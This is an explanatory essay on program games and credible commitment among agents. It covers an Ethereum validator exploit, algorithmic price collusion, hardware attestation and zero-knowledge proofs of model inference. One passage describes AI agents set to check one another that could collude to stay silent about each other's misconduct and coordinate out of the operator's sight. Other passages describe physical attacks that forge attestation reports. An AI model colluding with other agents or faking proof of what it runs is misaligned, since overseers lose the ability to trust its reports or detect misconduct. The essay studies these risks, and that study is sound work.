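
Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited this weakness in April 2023. They ran an Ethereum validator, a computer that takes turns proposing blocks. A validator normally has to sign a promise to publish a block unchanged before an intermediary, called a relay, reveals the contents. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, a German press report, describes what they did:

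1. They placed eight orders as bait for sandwich bots, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block.
2. The validator sent the relay a deliberately faulty signature, which the relay failed to check properly, so it revealed the bots' planned trades.
3. The network rejected the faulty block, which let the brothers build another one.
4. They left the bots' purchases in place but replaced their own bait purchases with large sales.

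The bots bought at inflated prices and lost about $25 million. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* gives the validator's penalty as one ether, then worth about $1,800. The brothers therefore gained roughly 14,000 times the penalty.

The courts did not make up for the weak penalty. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke later acquitted the brothers of wire fraud and money laundering. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she found that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation and described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use. She did not decide whether the scheme was right or broke other laws.

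The attack also depended on the bots' predictable behaviour. Jaredfromsubway.eth later lost more than $7.5 million for a similar reason. An attacker set up fake tokens and trades that looked profitable, and the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its real funds. The attacker arranged the trades so that these permissions stayed open, collected enough of them, and withdrew the money. An agent that responds predictably can be vulnerable even if its owner never publishes its code, because others can learn its behaviour by baiting it.

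Sun and colleagues illustrate manipulation with two cars at a junction. A mediator draws a random signal that tells each car to go fast, proceed with caution or stop. If both obey, each gets an average payoff of 4.3. A car that always had priority would get 7, so its owner could gain by paying the mediator anything less than 2.7 per encounter for favourable signals. The other owner would struggle to prove the manipulation because any single signal could have come up by chance.

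A car can also cheat by itself. A car told to proceed with caution while the other stops gets 6 if it obeys and 7 if it goes fast instead. A deposit of more than 1, which the car loses if it disobeys, removes this temptation. Letting the cars read each other's programs might not remove it, because the programs act on outside signals, and a car that misreads "caution" as "fast" gains without any change to its program.

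### Attacks that exist only in models

Nobody appears to have carried out the attacks that researchers have derived from the theory of ordered contracts. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach examine one such attack, on the auction in which users offer tips for space in the next block.

Suppose three users compete for two places, and each place is worth 2 to A, 3 to B and 5 to C. They know each other's values. In an ordinary auction, B and C each bid just over 2 and win. C could instead deploy a contract that offers a tiny tip if A and B both commit to an even smaller one, and bids just over 2 if they don't. C then gets a place almost free, and A and B have equal chances of getting the other. Both prefer this to the auction, so they comply.

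If A can commit first, it can threaten to bid just over 3, even though a place is worth only 2 to it. That bid would leave B without a place and force C to pay 3. B and C therefore agree to let A have one place and to enter a lottery for the other.

| Average payoff | A | B | C | Block producer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| C commits first | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | About 0 | 7.5 |
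| A commits first | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | About 0 | 6 |

When A commits first, C does worse than in the auction, although Landis and Schwartzbach describe the attack as benefiting all users at the expense of block producers. The same thing happens in one of their examples. The total value also falls, because the lottery sometimes gives the place to someone who values it less.

The attack works for larger groups if few users value a place much more highly than the rest do, and the leader can win over some of those few by promising them places too. Deploying the contract must also cost the attacker less than it saves on the tip. To keep the cost down, Landis and Schwartzbach suggest using a contract that lasts for many blocks, or one on a cheaper blockchain.

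*Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) analyses another attack of this kind, in which the people who supply an exchange with funds threaten a split to influence its fees. Both papers give theoretical results about what rational users could do with powerful enough contracts, whereas the losses from sandwich attacks and the 2023 exploit were real.

### Pricing algorithms as conditional commitments

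A shop's pricing algorithm might match a rival's price within minutes, whether the rival raises it or cuts it. This is a conditional commitment, although usually a temporary one. The rival can learn the rule without reading the code by changing its own price and watching how the shop responds. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) notes that earlier research treats pricing algorithms as commitments because firms change their prices more often than they revise the algorithms.

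Two sellers choosing between a high and a low price often face a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used so far, each earns 2 if both charge the high price, but a seller that undercuts the other earns 3. If the rival sets its prices by hand once a week, the undercutter keeps the extra profit for up to a week. An algorithm that responds within a minute ends the extra profit so quickly that undercutting is hardly worthwhile.

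Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, argues that such algorithms can make collusion inevitable. In his model, firms commit to their algorithms for a short time, their rivals may learn what the algorithms do, and each firm occasionally gets a chance to revise its own. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Both sellers start with algorithms that always charge the low price, so each earns 0.
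2. The first seller installs an algorithm that charges the high price only when the other does. This loses it nothing in the meantime.
3. When the second seller can revise its algorithm, it learns how the first one works. It earns 2 by charging the high price and 0 by staying with the low one, so it switches.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in a program game because both players submit their programs at the same time. Salcedo's sellers move at different times, so one can make an offer that the other can read and accept. He finds that, under certain conditions, their joint profits come close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) builds on his model and also concludes that collusion is inevitable. The argument is weaker if sellers can replace their algorithms at any moment, because the second seller may fear that the first will undercut it.

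Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that prices can rise without anyone trying to collude, as long as one firm can change its prices faster than the other. Suppose two firms each sell 12 − 2p + r units, where p is the firm's own price and r is its rival's, and neither has any costs. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose one firm's algorithm always responds with its most profitable price, while the other firm can change its price only occasionally.

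| | Slower firm's price | Faster firm's price | Slower firm's profit | Faster firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| One firm responds faster | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Full collusion | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The slower firm charges more because it knows that the faster one will then raise its price too. Both earn more without threats or an agreement. Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five online retailers and found that, as in the example, those with faster pricing technology charged less than slower rivals for the same products.

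Learning algorithms can also reach high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) credits Calvano and colleagues with showing that simple reinforcement learners can learn to sustain high prices by threatening to punish price cuts. But it argues that the more basic cause is the commitment a firm makes simply by deploying an algorithm. Cho and Williams find collusive prices in a model that rules out every channel for explicit or implicit collusion.

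Whether prices end up high depends partly on the kind of algorithm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys learning methods that provably reach the equilibrium of the one-shot pricing game, which is the competitive outcome. It contrasts them with methods that have produced higher prices in experiments, either by learning something like tit for tat or through statistical mistakes.

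### German petrol stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. It examines petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed records of stations' prices but no list of which stations used the software. They therefore looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how a station set its prices, such as changing them more often or responding faster to rivals.

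A simple comparison could mislead because stations might adopt the software just when their local market was becoming more profitable. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions made at each station's brand headquarters, which probably depended less on conditions at any one station.

They found that adoption raised average margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had only helped stations to predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the algorithms or their users needing time to learn.

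The study can't show how much the stations' ability to read each other's behaviour contributed to their margins. The researchers had to infer who used the software and never saw its code. Similar margins could have resulted from Salcedo's conditional offers, differences in speed or learning by trial and error.

### Competition law

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that the current legal theory of collusion targets explicit agreements and treats other ways of reaching the same prices as legal tacit collusion. Two sellers whose programs read each other's code and settle on a high price could therefore harm customers as much as a cartel without clearly breaking the law.

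Cases about shared pricing software have depended on what the sellers agreed to and what data they pooled. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court held that competing hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage over software that used landlords' non-public data to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that would limit the company's use of such data.

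Rules about secret data might not cover sellers that published their algorithms or watched each other's prices. Cho and Williams make a related point about proposed US legislation on non-public competitor data, since the high prices in their model don't depend on collusion. A regulator could instead restrict which algorithms firms may use, for example by requiring ones that provably lead to competitive prices. It would then need a way to check which algorithm a firm actually runs.

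Blockchains could make antitrust enforcement even harder. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that firms could use smart contracts to enforce price-fixing deals that no court would uphold, by tying cryptocurrency payments to compliance. If the firms used a private blockchain, outsiders might find it hard to prove that the deal existed.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma don't include effects on anyone outside the game. In the example with two firms, full collusion raises the price from 4 to 6 and each firm's profit from 32 to 36. The firms gain 8 in total, while their customers lose 28, partly by paying more and partly by buying less. Code disclosure works especially well in prisoner's dilemmas, so it can do the most harm to outsiders in the settings where it most helps the players.

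The same problem arises when an operator uses AI agents to check one another, as in Duclaux and colleagues' example of two systems that gain by staying silent about each other's misconduct. If the agents can read each other's programs, each could run a program that stays silent only if the other's does too. The operator would therefore want to read both programs while preventing the agents from reading each other's. Even then, the agents might coordinate in other ways, such as exchanging messages.

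## Engineering evidence on verifying and exposing code

The theorems about program games assume that the program a player reads is the one that will act, and that the player can tell what it will do. Since 2025, engineers have made the first assumption much more realistic, though checking it can still take a lot of computation. The second is realistic for short programs written to be checked, but not yet for large neural networks.

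### Attestation by secure hardware

A company could publish a cooperative agent and connect a different one to its bank account. One safeguard is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed environment that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for selling inventions. The hardware can produce evidence of which code it is running, and outsiders can check that evidence from a distance. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes this process, called remote attestation. For an agent that has disclosed its code, it would work as follows:

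1. The machine loads the agent into the sealed environment and records a fingerprint of the code, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, using a key derived from a secret inside the chip.
3. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The other agent checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read.

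Sakurai's measurements imply that the check takes about 15 milliseconds on an Intel machine, not counting the time to produce and send the report.

Attestation still requires trust in several parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that users must trust AMD and the cryptography, and must trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically, though they don't need to trust the cloud company's system software.

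In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker fits a device between the computer's memory and the memory slot. The processor encrypts data in memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. On Intel's designs, the attacker can obtain the attestation key and use it to sign false reports. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites two more attacks from the same year, WireTap and Heracles. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

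These attacks matter more in program games than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud company usually has little to gain by breaking into its customers' machines, but an agent's owner may gain a lot from a false report that its agent will cooperate. The agent should therefore run on a machine that its owner cannot touch.

Sakurai proposes a way to check this. A trusted organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence. Evidence from any other machine fails the check, even if an attacker has stolen that machine's key. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds.

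The scheme does not help if the organisation colludes with the agent's owner, or if the attacker does not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD server processors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement might be that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The method relies on mathematics instead of secure hardware:

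1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The commitment is a fingerprint that the provider cannot later match to different weights.
2. The provider runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. It commits to this record as well, and then computes random-looking challenges from its commitments. It cannot know the challenges before it has fixed the record.
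4. It answers the challenges, and the answers form the proof. Anyone can check them against the published commitment without having the weights.

The challenges let the checker verify a huge number of calculations at once. Suppose the provider claims that a million equations hold. The checker multiplies the difference between the two sides of each equation by a random number and adds up the results. The total is 0 if all the equations hold. If even one fails, and the checker uses remainder arithmetic with about 2 billion possible values, the chance that the total is still 0 is about 1 in 2 billion. A technique called sumcheck then halves the number of terms at each step, so a million terms take about 20 steps.

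Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the calculation must be exactly repeatable. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, so their results can change with the software or with how many requests the computer processes together. One changed word can alter the rest of the reply. To avoid this, proof systems such as Solberg's convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. Solberg's version of one model chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. An owner who wants to prove what its agent did must therefore use the whole-number version as the agent.

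In 2025, published results were mostly for small models or very slow. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* does not describe the experiment behind its figure for a larger model, but cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core.

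Two systems from November 2026, Solberg's Sable and FlashProve, handle much larger models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses as a baseline.

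| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce a proof | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, on average | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |

FlashProve is faster than Sable partly because its model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and with FlashProve it takes about 72 to 94 times the GPU time. But Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs only 6.4 cents in computing. Two companies negotiating a contract could afford that and wait two minutes, but a trading bot could not wait that long.

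The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model that FlashProve used.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes less computation. The provider commits to its record in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals values only along a path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds and should catch a provider that swaps in a different model, but it could miss a small change away from the path. The provider also has to reveal the weights along the path.

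### What a proof covers

A valid proof may not cover what the other agent needs to know. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply the provider has cut short passes as a complete but shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and how the model made its random choices.

An owner who controls an agent's randomness can rerun the agent until it chooses the action the owner prefers, and then prove that run. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number the client supplies.

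Instructions matter even more, because the same model may cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. A proof about the weights is therefore little evidence of how an agent with a hidden prompt will behave. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to cover the prompt, the numerical precision and the amount of reasoning without disclosing the prompt. It is an unreviewed preprint by one author, and its main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

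Errors in the proof software could also let a false claim through. FlashProve's developers verified their protocol with the proof checker Lean but, according to Help Net Security, they do not promise that their paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the verified program on every test proof.

### Acting outside the verified program

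Attestation and inference proofs can link a program to an output, but they don't stop its owner from ignoring that output, replacing the program before the next decision, or acting through someone else. Suppose one charitable fund's verified agent gives $10,000 to climate causes on condition that another fund's agent does the same. The first fund could then cut $10,000 from its separate climate budget and spend it on its own town. It would in effect have defected, even though both agents behaved as disclosed.

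The owner can rule out some of these moves by giving the verified program sole control of what is at stake. For example, a smart contract could hold the money and release it only on receiving a valid proof, or the sealed environment could hold the only key to an account. This works for digital assets set aside entirely for the deal, but not for a company's other budgets or for promises that its employees have to carry out.

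### Predicting what a program will do

Even if the disclosed program is certain to act, someone reading its code may be unable to predict what it will do. No checker can correctly predict for every program whether it will cooperate, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises this argument. No procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. But a particular program can still be predictable. An owner who wants to be trusted can write a program that is easy to check, and a reader can refuse to cooperate with the rest, as DupocBot does.

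Restricted programming languages avoid the problem. In Tennenholtz's language without loops, every program finishes within a known number of steps, so a reader could in principle try it on every input. The contrary program cannot exist in such a language, because running this checker on itself would take more steps than the program can run. Checking every input may still take too long, since 60 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion billion combinations. Designers also need to limit the number of inputs or keep the program's structure simple.

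### Reading a neural network

A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its text also always finishes, so the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle to verifying it than Rice's theorem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test.

Having the weights doesn't solve this, because no single weight stands for a rule such as "defect if the other agent is weak". Anyone can download the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg used and follow every multiplication in it, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together.

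Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and trace how one pattern leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that the model added two numbers by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately. When they asked it how it had done the sum, it described the carrying method that schools teach. An agent's own account of how it decides may therefore be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

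Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Better tools would raise that share, but a reader in a program game needs to know that no prompt the agent might receive will make it defect, which takes more than explaining individual replies.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that testing can't provide that assurance if the owner can change the agent's behaviour on untested inputs. Language models can read short strategy programs fairly well, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test whether they can predict another model's behaviour from its weights.

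### Letting a short program decide

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by having a model write a short program and letting only that program make the decision. The other side then has to understand the program, not the model that wrote it. Howard's cooperative program, for example, is short enough for a person to read in a few minutes.

For longer programs, a reader can ask for a machine-checked proof that the program has a certain property. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used this approach, called formal verification, for cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but that even experts find it slow and error-prone. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) adds that its expense still keeps it rare in production software.

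AI is reducing the effort needed to verify code. Lean (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety-checking component of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days with help from Claude. The estimate without AI was five to six months. The work took 39,000 lines of formal mathematics, so proving a property of a whole language is still a large project. Verifying a program that decides whether to cooperate in one game should take far less work.

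A formal proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. A proof of the wrong property would not have saved The DAO from its faulty code. Short programs also suit only decisions that can be specified in advance. A program can release a payment when a file arrives, but to judge whether the file contains good work, it may have to call a language model, and then anyone reading the program has to predict a neural network again.

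### What disclosure exposes

Publishing an agent's weights gives competitors a product that may have been expensive to develop. Proofs can leak weights too. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A service that proved one reply per second would produce that many in under six hours. He therefore recommends the current system for models whose weights are already public.

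FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warned that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. One commitment covers about 16 million requests before the provider has to repeat a 39-minute preparation.

In a negotiation, an agent's instructions may be more sensitive than its weights because they can contain the owner's highest acceptable price, deadline or other options. Keeping this information in a separate file, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, helps only if the agent's code does not otherwise reveal it.

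Disclosure can also make an agent easier to attack. Someone who has a model's weights can search for inputs that make it misbehave, as often as they like, without the owner noticing. An outsider who can only send requests is slower and easier to detect. The damage may spread to other agents, because many are likely to use the same few underlying models and share their weaknesses. Disclosing a short decision program exposes much less, provided that the program contains no secrets and its owner doesn't mind the opponent knowing its rule.

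### Disclosing less

An agent can sometimes prove one relevant fact without revealing the rest. For example, it could prove that it uses the same model an independent evaluator tested. Researchers are also working on proofs about how developers trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, others are trying to prove how much computation a developer used in training.

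Although these proofs expose little, the reader must know which fact to ask for. The most useful fact about a neural network would be that it never defects against a cooperator, but the inference proofs described here cover only individual replies. Proving a single property is therefore most promising when a short program makes the decision.

A trusted third party could instead read all of an agent's code and report only its verdict. It could publish the fingerprint of a program it has approved, and remote attestation could then show that this program is running. The other agent would never see the code, and each check would take milliseconds. This is probably the most practical arrangement today for agents that must keep their code secret. But the third party could take bribes, a risk Sun and colleagues raise about mediators, and it would be no better than anyone else at understanding a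 neural network.

In the sealed environment that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, only copies of the agents see the code. But a player that hosts the machine could use the physical attacks to steal the other's code and forge the report that everything went as agreed, so neither player should be the host. Even a neutral host is a risk for very valuable secrets, because repairing the hardware doesn't make a stolen secret private again.

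### Commitment and transparency in *Multi-Agent Risks*

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call credible commitment "dual-use" because it supports both cooperation and coercion. On the positive side, an AI system could commit to erasing private information it receives, which people cannot reliably do. Agents could also carry out agreements with conditions too complicated for ordinary contracts.

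The power to commit also makes extortion more effective. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can commit to restoring their data. An agent can also harm itself by committing too rigidly to cooperation, since others can adapt to exploit it. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose offer of unlimited shrimp some have blamed for its bankruptcy.

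They are most concerned about commitments that nobody can reverse after a mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it left little chance to stop the escalation. Human supervision does not always prevent such mistakes. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

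Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend limiting where AI agents can make commitments, keeping humans involved when the stakes are high, and studying commitments that the parties can renegotiate. They also favour reputation systems based on unique identifiers for agents. A reputation can support threats too, but an agent has to earn it by carrying out threats even when doing so harms the agent itself, and others may punish it later.

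Engineering evidence is more favorable to transparency, but does not yet show that it works in practice. Agents that read or simulate each other could in theory avoid losses from mistrust, but reading each other's code "has yet to find practical applications", and nobody had studied simulation with strategic agents in the real world. The 2026 proof systems supply one missing part, evidence of which model produced a reply. However, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to integrate it into its commercial services.

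The advice to keep humans involved conflicts with the rule that programs in a program game are final. If a trustee's overseer can step in and keep the money, disclosing an honest program is worth little. A narrower power to intervene might avoid this conflict. For example, the overseer could be allowed to cancel the deal only by returning the money, which would leave the trustor with 0, the same as if it had never trusted. Similarly, an overseer could be allowed to withdraw a threat but not to make one. Promises would then keep most of their value, while threats would become less credible.
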